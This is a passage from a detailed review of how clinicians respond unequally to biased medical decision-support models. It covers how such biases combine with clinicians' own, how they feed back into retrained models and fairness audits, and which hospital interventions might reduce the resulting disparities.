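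The last column helps to explain why. A recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, and the effect was almost the same whether or not the model was biased. Clinicians apparently did not notice the bias, or did not adjust for it. They may have followed recommendations equally readily for every man, which would have been enough to produce the disparity. The main results give adherence only for all the men together, so they do not show whether this happened.

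The summaries stated race and religion explicitly. One explained that a man had not been drinking because he was "a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, a voice or a photograph might have triggered more bias, so they can't rule out that participants were biased before they saw any advice. Participants who guessed the purpose of the study may also have answered more carefully. Neither possibility casts doubt on the effect of the biased recommendations, because the researchers assigned the advice at random. But if clinicians in real emergencies have such a bias, the experiment does not show how it would combine with the model's.

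### Recommendations and flags

When the same biased output appeared as a flag, clinicians' decisions showed no significant racial or religious disparity. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people free to use their own judgement.

The evidence for this is uneven. Clinicians clearly followed biased recommendations more than biased flags, and the difference (2.82 versus 0.87) is far too large to be chance. But the racial disparity was not significantly larger with biased recommendations than with biased flags. A rough comparison of the odds ratios, 1.54 and 1.12, gives a P value of about 0.25. The same comparison for Muslim men gives about 0.03.

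Good advice also has less effect when it is given as a flag. An unbiased recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, but an unbiased flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For the other participants, neither biased nor unbiased flags had a significant effect. A flag that everyone ignores is useless, even though it can't spread a model's bias.

Clinicians followed unbiased flags and ignored biased ones, as a hospital would want. Adam and colleagues suggest that they did so because the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, which clinicians found unreasonable. If so, they were reacting to the number of flags rather than to whom the flags concerned, and they might not have noticed the same bias in a model that raised fewer flags.

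### Biased models and explanations

A larger medical experiment suggests that avoiding explicit recommendations is not enough. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause of a patient's acute respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed two patients without help, three with a standard model's scores, and three with scores from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

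| Help from the model | Diagnostic accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 and recommended no treatment, so its output was closer to a flag than to a recommendation, but clinicians still followed it. One difference from the hotline experiment is that the model estimated the same thing the clinicians had to estimate. Someone judging the likelihood of pneumonia can simply adopt the model's score, whereas someone who sees a flag for violence still has to decide whether the risk justifies calling the police.

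The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the chest X-ray had most influenced the score. Regulators had hoped that such explanations would let clinicians spot a model's mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which the heatmap for a pneumonia score highlighted bones instead of lungs, because the model was responding to signs of old age such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who did not have it. Overall, explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have had no benefit or have recovered more than half of the lost points, but they did not recover all of them.

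None of the models in this trial was biased by race or sex, which matters because people often cite the trial as evidence about discrimination. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, one model always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, another always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and the third always rated COPD as likely when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

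All three models also overestimated the likelihood of disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women, which therefore rates women's risk too low. That is a realistic danger, but it would lead to missed diagnoses, and the trial tested only models that overestimated disease.

The trial therefore measures how much accuracy clinicians lose by following systematically wrong advice, not how much a biased model widens a gap between groups. That gap depends on how the wrong advice is distributed between the groups. Suppose the standard model's scores are sound for everyone in group A but systematically wrong for 30% of group B, and the trial's figures apply. With the model, accuracy would rise from 73% to about 76% for group A and fall from 73% to about 72% for group B.

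### Withholding unreliable predictions

If clinicians can't spot a model's mistakes, the software could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). When the software withheld a prediction, it displayed "the model defers to you". Before they began, clinicians had to confirm that this message did not mean the disease was absent.

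The results below cover only the predictions that the software would withhold, which were nearly all wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the disease | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the instructions, or the diseases that still had scores may have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had not used decision support before, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with two points higher among those who had, though the researchers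 treat this comparison as exploratory.

The finding is less certain than the paper's title implies. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and withholding wrong predictions restored accuracy almost to its level without AI. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% when the software withheld them. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The software also had an advantage it could not have in a hospital, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

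Jabbour and colleagues did not compare groups of patients, but if a model is unreliable mainly for one group, the software will withhold predictions mainly for that group. For example, it might withhold them for 10% of the patients in group A who need treatment and 30% of those in group B. In the study, clinicians without AI missed 31% of needed treatments where the model was unreliable and 15% elsewhere. With the software, they missed 42% and 11%. At those rates, the software would reduce missed treatments in group A from about 17% to 14% and leave them at about 20% in group B. The gap between the groups would double from about three percentage points to six without clinicians ever seeing a biased prediction.

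### When overriding a biased model helps

Clinicians can correct for a model's bias by overriding it more often for one group, but only if they override its incorrect predictions. In a hypothetical example, a model warns doctors about opioid misuse, and doctors who act on a warning withhold opioids. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 60 of whom are misusing opioids, and the model identifies all 60. It also wrongly warns about 40 other patients in group A and 90 in group B.

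| What doctors do | Opioids withheld, A | Opioids withheld, B | Wrongly withheld, A | Wrongly withheld, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every warning | 100 | 150 | 40 | 90 |
| Override 50 false warnings in B | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Override 50 warnings in B at random | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Override 20 false warnings in A | 80 | 150 | 20 | 90 |

Doctors who check group B's charts and override 50 false warnings eliminate the disparity. Their override rate is 33% for B and zero for A. An auditor who didn't know that the model was biased might mistake this difference for bias in how the doctors responded.

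If doctors override the same number of warnings at random, the totals are equal, but patients don't get equal care. Of the 50 warnings that doctors dismiss, 30 are false and 20 are true, so 60 patients in group B still go without opioids they should have, and doctors miss 20 cases of misuse. This could happen if doctors knew that the model was less accurate for group B and discounted its warnings without looking further. Discounting them may be warranted, but doctors can't tell from that alone which warnings are wrong.

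In the last row, doctors believe a stereotype about opioid misuse in group B. They question only the warnings about group A, where misuse seems surprising, and correctly override 20 of them. Each override improves a patient's care, but the difference between the groups in wrongly withheld opioids grows from 50 patients to 70 because the doctors' bias adds to the model's.

### When the two biases add, cancel or amplify

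The combined effect of a model's bias and a clinician's bias depends partly on how the clinician uses the output. Suppose the true risk is 30% in both groups, but a model rates group B at 40%. A clinician who averages the model's score with their own correct estimate will get 35%. If they underestimate group B's risk by ten points, the two errors cancel and the average is 30%, but if they overestimate it by ten points, as the model does, the average is 40%. Averaging therefore can't produce an error larger than the model's or the clinician's, whichever is greater.

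Biases in warnings and in clinicians' responses to them multiply rather than add. Suppose a model issues 100 warnings about group A and 150 about group B, and clinicians act on 60% of A's and 80% of B's. They then act on 60 warnings in A and 120 in B, a gap of 60. If clinicians had acted on 60% of the warnings in both groups, the model's bias alone would have produced a gap of 30. If the model had issued 100 warnings about each group, the clinicians' bias alone would have produced a gap of 20. The combined gap is therefore 10 warnings larger than the sum of the two.

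When the output recommends care and group B receives too little of it, the two biases together cause less harm than the sum of what each would cause alone, as in the earlier example with a gap of 70 patients. This is because the biases affect some of the same patients: clinicians would have dismissed the flags of some patients whom the model fails to flag.

These calculations assume that the model does not change how clinicians think, but over time it may. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Glickman and Sharot showing that biased algorithms can amplify people's biases, and that interacting with AI can do so more than interacting with other people.

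von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, observed such a change with 46 lay people in Britain. Participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical disease that they had been told was very rare in Europe. They then saw a model's suggestion and could revise their answer. Each participant judged 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with a model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that exactly half of each model's suggestions were correct.

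The balanced model's suggestions reduced the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while the biased model's raised them by about 58%. Over the session, participants using the biased model also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its suggestion, and those using the balanced model became less likely to. The biased model had evidently changed participants' expectations as well as their responses to its advice.

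Participants also became wary of the biased model, but they did not correct for its errors well. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched to the model's answer 12% of the time with the biased model and 55% with the balanced one. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they changed it about 25% of the time with the biased model and 42% with the balanced one. They were therefore less likely to change their answer when the biased model was right than when it was wrong.

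Von Felten and colleagues call this a compound of human and AI bias. The human part was base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common a disease is. Their experiment tested a bias toward a disease rather than against a group of patients, and its model was wrong half the time, an error rate no hospital would accept. Still, if clinicians respond the same way, switching off a biased model would not immediately restore their earlier judgement.

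Inconsistent advice should have a weaker effect than consistent advice, according to Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*. Their study is a computer simulation, loosely based on police patrols, and contains no data from patients or clinicians. Noise here means random variation in advice about the same case. Human colleagues are noisy advisers, whereas the researchers assume that an algorithm gives the same advice every time. Each simulated decision-maker starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that intervention is needed, and updates it as follows:

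Updated belief = (initial belief)^b + noise

Clinicians intervene if the result is at least 0.5. The advice is neutral when b is 1, pushes them toward intervening when b is smaller, and pushes them away from it when b is larger.

Suppose initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, and the advice is neutral for group A but has a b of 0.5 for group B. Without noise, decision-makers intervene for 50% of A and 75% of B, because the square root of any belief above 0.25 is more than 0.5. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, they intervene for 50% of A and 67% of B, so the gap falls from 25 percentage points to 17.

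Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that noisy human advice can be preferable to consistent algorithmic advice when the bias is strong, because the noise leads decision-makers to fall back on their own beliefs. This is true of the averages, but individual decisions become more random. Someone in group A with an initial belief of 0.2 would never face intervention without noise, but would face it 20% of the time with noise. Noise reduces the disparity but doesn't help anyone identify the right patients. Falling back on one's own beliefs makes decisions fairer only if those beliefs are less biased than the advice.

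In the simulation, decision-makers with strong beliefs were hard to persuade. When half leaned toward intervening and half leaned against it, they responded to advice to intervene but hardly at all to advice against it. The formula itself may explain much of this pattern, which the researchers compare with political polarisation. To change a decision, b has to fall to 0.5 for someone who starts at 0.25 but rise above 2.4 for someone who starts at 0.75, and the simulations only used values up to 2.

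## How unequal responses become bias in the next model

When a hospital updates a model, it may train the new version on the records of patients whose care the old version influenced. If clinicians acted on the old version's output more readily for one group, the new version can be biased even though the old one was fair.

### From a response to a label

How clinicians respond to a flag determines who gets a test or treatment, and therefore what goes into the record. Developers later take labels from the record, a new model learns to match them, and clinicians respond to that model's output. In the feedback loop Ueda and colleagues describe, clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the algorithm relearns them. Clinicians can also start a loop by not acting on correct recommendations.

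The direction of the new bias depends on the label. Suppose groups A and B each include 100 patients who will deteriorate without treatment. The old model flags all of them, and clinicians act on 80% of the flags in A and 60% in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will deteriorate without treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Patients whose flags clinicians act on | 80 | 60 |
| Cases if the label is a diagnosis recorded only when clinicians act | 80 | 60 |
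| Cases if the label is deterioration and treatment prevents half of it | 60 | 70 |

If the new model is trained with diagnosis as the label, it underestimates group B's risk, and the error can grow with each update. Suppose the new model flags only 80 patients in A and 60 in B. If clinicians respond as before, they will diagnose 64 in A and 36 in B. A third model trained on those diagnoses could miss 36 of the 100 patients in A and 64 of the 100 in B.

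If the label is deterioration, the bias is reversed. Treatment prevents 40 cases in A and 30 in B, so the new model rates B as riskier, although both groups had the same risk before treatment. It also underestimates both groups' risk without treatment, because the cases that clinicians prevented look like false alarms.

This second error narrows the gap in treatment between the groups, but mainly by reducing treatment more in A than in B. If the new model flags 60 of the 100 patients in A and 70 in B, clinicians responding as before will treat 48 and 42. The gap will shrink from 20 patients to six, but the number treated will fall from 140 to 90, and 25 more patients will deteriorate.

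A high risk score can also lead clinicians to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If clinicians had already offered ECMO to group B less often, more of its patients would have died, and a model trained on their records could put the whole group below the cut-off.

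### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

A model can learn a difference between groups only if its inputs distinguish them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analysed what happens when clinicians test one group less and developers label untested patients as healthy. If the groups have the same features, and those features indicate the same risk in both, the model ranks patients equally well in each group. In the example above, such a model would learn from an average of 70 diagnoses per 100 cases and underestimate risk for A and B alike.

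In simulations, gaps in accuracy appeared when the groups differed in risk or had different signs of the same disease. Undertesting the higher-risk group widened the gap a lot because that group had most of the cases that could be missed, while undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect.

A model can infer patients' race even when race is left out of its inputs. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words that stated race from nursing notes on about 58,000 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. Given one Black and one White patient at random, their best model could tell which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Forty-two physicians who each read ten of the redacted notes guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

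Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others may reflect how nurses examine and describe people. "Pale" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was White, which could mean that nurses were missing skin changes in Black patients. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston figure only to 73%.

The researchers then tested whether a model would use such clues to copy biased decisions. They took the Boston notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for treatment. They also simulated treatment decisions that favoured White patients. With a ten-percentage-point bias, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received treatment. They trained a simple model to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether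 the patient had the condition, and repeated the simulation 100 times at each level of bias.

The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A ten-point gap in the training data produced a gap of about three points in its recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly ten. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the model could not infer race perfectly. However, the training gap covers only eligible patients, who were half of the total. If the recommendation gap covers all patients, the model kept about 60% to 67% of the bias rather than about a third.

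No clinician used the recommendations, so the experiment shows how a bias gets from labels into a model, but not how clinicians would act on them. Real decisions could also be easier for a model to learn than these invented ones, which depended only on race and the condition. In the New York notes, nurses used the word "demanding" more often about Black patients. If doctors undertreat patients described that way, a model could learn the pattern from the word without having to infer race.

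### Labels that exist only for some patients

Selective labels are outcomes known only for patients someone acted on. A biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, but if nobody orders one, the record may never show it. Developers can count untested patients as healthy or leave them out, and the two choices can produce opposite errors.

Suppose an algorithm flags 200 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and half of the flagged patients in each group have the disease. Clinicians test most of the flagged patients in A, but test those in B only when other signs are alarming.

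| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 150 | 80 |
| Tested patients with the disease | 90 | 64 |
| Apparent risk if untested patients count as healthy | 45% | 32% |
| Apparent risk if developers leave out untested patients | 60% | 80% |

The true risk is 50% in both groups. According to Chang and colleagues, many models for sepsis and hospital infections count untested patients as healthy because a model trained only on tested patients might apply to very few people.

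Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that a model trained only on tested patients can fail badly. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would then have a procedure to restore blood flow. They scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

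Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers checked the scores against deaths and other serious heart events in the next 30 days. The AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients who had these events tended to have lower scores than those who did not. These events are an imperfect sign of missed disease, but the change of outcome can't fully explain the low AUROC, because models trained to detect heart attacks on data from a Chinese hospital had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same untested patients and events.

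The likely cause is how doctors choose whom to test. They usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a sign of disease. Among untested patients, a normal ECG is reassuring. The study did not examine bias between demographic groups, but clinicians who demand stronger evidence before testing group B would create the same kind of distortion.

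### Why fairness checks can pass

Auditors usually compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so a bias in the records can hide the same bias in the model. Suppose a new model flags exactly the 80 patients in A and 60 in B whom clinicians diagnosed in the earlier example. Measured against the recorded diagnoses, its sensitivity is 100% in both groups. Its real sensitivity is 80% in A and 60% in B, but the audit doesn't count the patients it misses because their illness was never recorded.

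*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among people with known outcomes, and considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. That helps only if the second model is sound, and it may have learned from the same selected patients.

When treatment changes the outcome, a perfect model can fail an audit against recorded outcomes. Suppose a model flags the 100 patients in each group who would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the flagged patients in group A and 30 in group B, so 60 and 70 still deteriorate. An auditor will calculate positive predictive values of 60% and 70% and may conclude that the model raises too many false alarms about group A. A biased model that predicted 60 cases in group A and 70 in group B would match the records exactly.

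*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) found this effect in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. The researchers built a model to predict whether a family would be the subject of another call within six months if nobody investigated the first one. The standard check showed that its calibration differed between Black and White families. But staff were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families, and investigation reduced the risk of another call. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the model was well calibrated for both groups.

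Their adjustment estimates what would have happened without an investigation, using similar cases that staff did not investigate. Omitted-variable bias can distort this estimate, as it can other comparisons based on records. The researchers also found that standard methods for making a model fairer can increase the disparity in untreated risk, because those methods equalise the wrong quantity.

Overall accuracy after deployment can mislead a hospital too. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports simulations in which effective treatment lowered a model's measured accuracy, even though the model still predicted untreated risk as well as before. A hospital might then retrain or abandon a useful model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also remain accurate while harming patients. The ECMO model would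 do this because it would help cause the deaths it predicted.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital records provide evidence for parts of the loop. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients matched by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At a Boston hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had blood cultures, which help diagnose serious infections. Troponin tests, which check for heart damage, were given to 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients. Differences at a Michigan hospital were similar.

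If developers counted untested patients as healthy, these differences in testing could lead a model to underestimate infections in Black patients and heart damage in White patients. The differences are small, though, and the study could not establish why they arose. It also looked at ordinary testing decisions, not responses to a model.

Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, is a real example of retraining. Family doctors there have had access to its third version since 2012 or 2013. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a fourth version on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already have been acting on the third version's scores.

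The researchers warn that if the old score prompts effective care, the new version could underestimate patients' risk without that care. Suppose the old score gives a patient a 30% risk, and extra care reduces the risk for such patients to 20%. The new version, trained on those results, predicts 20%, so doctors stop providing the extra care and the risk rises again. If doctors had provided that care mainly in wealthier areas, the new version would underestimate patients' risk the most there. The researchers propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would preserve the 30% warning but make predictions slightly less accurate. They did not measure how much doctors' responses had altered the data.

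A team at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto came closest to observing the loop directly. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined how the predictions of a model in clinical use affected clinicians' actions and the outcome labels. Their stated subject is the model's performance rather than differences between groups of patients.

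No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed unequal responses through a hospital's records and into a biased new model. Researchers have demonstrated this full sequence only in simulations and worked examples. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, based on intensive care data, in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair other models as well as the ones in use. A hospital could therefore pass a bias on to another model without retraining the one that clinicians had responded to unequally.

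To break the loop, developers need some information that clinicians' responses have not distorted. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that pausing an intervention allows an unbiased test of the model, but clinicians could hardly stop treating patients they believe to be in danger. Developers can instead give extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the simulations by Schubert and colleagues, this worked only when the weights reflected everything that had influenced the decision to test, including facts the model did not have.

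Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions left their chance of recovery unknown, and treats the experts' answers as imperfect guesses. If the experts share the treating clinicians' assumptions about a group, their guesses could put the same bias back into the labels.

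## Reducing unequal responses, and who is legally answerable for them

A hospital that finds its clinicians responding unequally can change what they see, limit how they may act on it, train them, or check their decisions afterwards. The most encouraging results come from making clinicians assess every patient in the same way, though the evidence is thin. Bias training has temporarily changed test scores, but researchers have not shown that it changes care. In the United States, hospitals are legally answerable for discrimination in how their staff use decision support, but the most specific legal duties cover only tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs.

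Changing the display is usually the cheapest option, but it has limits. In the crisis hotline experiment, descriptive flags reduced the influence of good advice as well as biased advice. Reordering the buttons in the dermatology experiment did not change the skin-tone gap.

### A mandatory assessment for blood clots

Hospital patients are at risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot that forms in a vein and may travel to the lungs. Doctors can reduce the risk with preventive treatment, such as blood-thinning drugs, but the drugs are unsafe for some patients. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore introduced software that made doctors complete a checklist of each patient's risk factors and reasons to avoid the drugs, then recommended a treatment. *Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support* (Lau, Haider and colleagues, 2015) compared prescriptions before and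 after the change for 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 medical patients.

| Patients prescribed the appropriate prevention | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 70.1% | 56.6% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 88.0% |

The table assigns the figures to the two groups in the order of the abstract's phrase "black and white patients". If that order is right, White patients received worse care before the change. This is plausible because *Racial Disparities in Administration of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis After Severe Traumatic Injuries*, a study of 285,341 patients, also found that Black patients were slightly more likely than White patients to receive preventive treatment. The Johns Hopkins result is therefore weak evidence that mandatory software corrects the undertreatment of Black patients, although the same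 method might do that too.

Lau and colleagues conclude that the software eliminated the racial disparities on both services. The trauma figures support this well, since a gap of 13.5 percentage points almost disappeared. On the medical service, the gap fell from 7.8 points to 3.8 and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.082). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 8 points for the remaining gap, which includes the original gap.

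The medical figures also look different if we count the patients who did not get appropriate prevention. These were 38.3% of White patients and 30.5% of Black patients before the change, and 12.0% and 8.2% after it. Although the gap in percentage points halved, White patients were 26% more likely than Black patients to miss out before the change and 46% more likely after it. The large improvement in both groups matters more than either measure of the gap.

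The study had no comparison group, and the hospital's clot-prevention team introduced several other measures over the years, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. But there is good reason to expect it to help, since doctors who had to complete the checklist could no longer forget the assessment for some patients or skip it because those patients looked healthy.

Doctors can still be biased in how they fill in the checklist. Suppose they record reduced mobility for 90% of the immobile patients in group A and 70% of those in group B. The software will recommend too little prevention for a larger share of patients in B than in A. If the hospital checks prescriptions against the recorded answers, it will find that doctors followed the recommendations equally well for both groups.

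A prescription also doesn't guarantee that the patient receives the drug. Owodunni, Haut and colleagues (2020), in *Using electronic health record system triggers to target delivery*, report that patients at the same hospital often missed prescribed doses, most often because they refused them, and that the rate of missed doses differed by race. On four wards, the hospital tried a second alert, which paged a nurse educator when a patient missed a dose. The educator found out why and, if the patient had refused the dose, offered a conversation, a leaflet in one of eight languages, or a short video.

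On those wards, missed doses fell from 10.6% to 6.2% for White patients and from 7.4% to 4.9% for Black patients. The rates hardly changed on 12 comparison wards. The size of the effect is uncertain because the hospital did not choose the wards at random and the educator reached only 272 of the 726 patients eligible for a visit, but the program seems to have helped both groups without overriding anyone's refusal. Stricter rules for prescribers could not have prevented these missed doses, because the doctors had already ordered the drug.

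### Prompts that clinicians can ignore

Software can also make an action more likely without requiring it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a trial using a model that predicts whether cancer patients will die within six months. The model served the same purpose as the printed lists that Parikh and colleagues had tried earlier. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) gives the results after 16 weeks, for 14,607 patients. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the same trial's results to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients.

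Nine clinics began with usual care and switched to the new system at randomly assigned times. After the switch, clinicians received a weekly email comparing the number of conversations they had held about goals and end-of-life wishes with their colleagues' numbers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week whose predicted risk of death was at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician received a text message suggesting the conversation, unless they had ticked a box to opt out or had recently held one.

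In the first report, clinicians held the conversation in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients before the switch and 15.2% after it. In the second, the figures were 3.4% and 13.5%. After adjustment for clinic and time period, the odds of a conversation in the second report were 2.6 times as high with the prompts, a smaller increase than in the raw figures. Conversations also became more common with patients whom the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

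The first report contains no results by race. In the second, the prompts had a significant effect in every group of patients, and the effect did not differ significantly by race. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because only about 20% of encounters were with Black patients. If clinicians talked to them as often as to everyone else, they held only about 32 such conversations with Black patients before the switch. The increase in odds could have been 50% larger for one race than for another without the difference being significant.

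Care can still be unequal even if prompts have the same effect in both groups. If clinicians hold the conversation with 4% of high-risk patients in group A and 2% in group B, and prompts multiply the odds by 2.6 in both, the rates rise to about 10% and 5%, and the gap grows from two percentage points to about five. Clinicians in the trial still held no conversation in more than 80% of encounters with flagged patients, so they kept considerable discretion over which patients to have it with.

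The prompts had a larger effect among patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Their conversation rate rose from 0.9% of encounters to 5.2%, compared with a rise from 1.3% to 4.4% for all patients (P = 0.03 for the difference in effect). The prompts may have countered clinicians' biases, as Manz and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared effects across five characteristics, and even if no real differences existed, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of at least one P value this low. If Medicaid patients accounted for about 6% of encounters before the switch, as they did in the first report, the 0.9% represents only about seven conversations.

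For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 cancer clinicians in New York before a similar model was introduced. The clinicians expected it to prompt earlier conversations and help colleagues give patients a consistent message. They also warned against relying on it too much, and some wanted evidence of its accuracy before they changed any decisions.

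One social worker in the study said that many Chinese immigrant patients want to know how long they have to live so that they can prepare for death properly. Knowing this could help a clinician offer something a patient values. But unequal responses can come from respect for a group as well as prejudice against it, and a clinician trying to respect this preference could share a prediction more readily with Chinese patients than with others, without asking any of them what they want.

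### The cost of less discretion

When a hospital limits clinicians' freedom to override a model, it blocks justified overrides along with biased ones. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and 80 of the flags are correct in A and 60 in B. Clinicians act on 90% of the correct flags in A and 75% of those in B, and on 30% of the false flags in both groups.

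| What the hospital allows | Needed treatments missed, A | Needed treatments missed, B | Unnecessary treatments, A | Unnecessary treatments, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide | 8 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Clinicians must follow every flag | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Making clinicians follow every flag gives 23 more patients a treatment they need and 42 more a treatment they don't. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the treatment is a conversation or a blood test, and terrible if it is surgery. It also replaces a gap between the groups of seven missed treatments with one of 20 unnecessary treatments, because the model is less accurate for group B and clinicians no longer reject any of its false flags.

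A hospital that forbids overrides would also lose information, because a sharp rise in overrides may be a sign that the model has stopped working well. Limiting clinicians' discretion does not help patients whom the model fails to flag, either. In the children's emergency department, for example, the large racial difference in sepsis treatment was among children without an alert.

The clot-prevention software avoids the worst of this problem because it makes the assessment mandatory but lets the doctor record reasons against treatment. A hospital could do the same with a machine-learning score by requiring clinicians to review, but not necessarily treat, every flagged patient. Reviewing a patient takes longer than dismissing an alert with a click. The requirement would suit alerts that are usually right and concern a serious danger, but if the model is usually wrong, clinicians would mostly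 hurry through the reviews.

### Training and changed test scores

Many hospitals instead try to reduce clinicians' bias through training. The courses typically explain the harm that bias does and teach ways to manage it, such as imagining the patient's point of view or looking for personal details that set the patient apart from a stereotype. The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* concludes that such courses can raise awareness and encourage people to aim for equal care, but that these effects don't last and nobody has shown that the courses change behaviour.

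According to the review, Lai and colleagues tested nine brief interventions outside medicine. All nine reduced implicit preferences immediately, but the effects lasted only hours or days. A longer course that taught undergraduates several techniques reduced their implicit preference scores for eight weeks, but researchers have not reproduced this result.

Even a lasting fall in scores might do little for patients. Suppose a course lowers doctors' average score on the Implicit Association Test by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. If the correlation between scores and behaviour is 0.15, and the associations the test measures cause the behaviour, behaviour would change by 0.075 of a standard deviation. A trial would need thousands of doctors to detect a change that small. If the correlation has some other cause, behaviour might not change at all.

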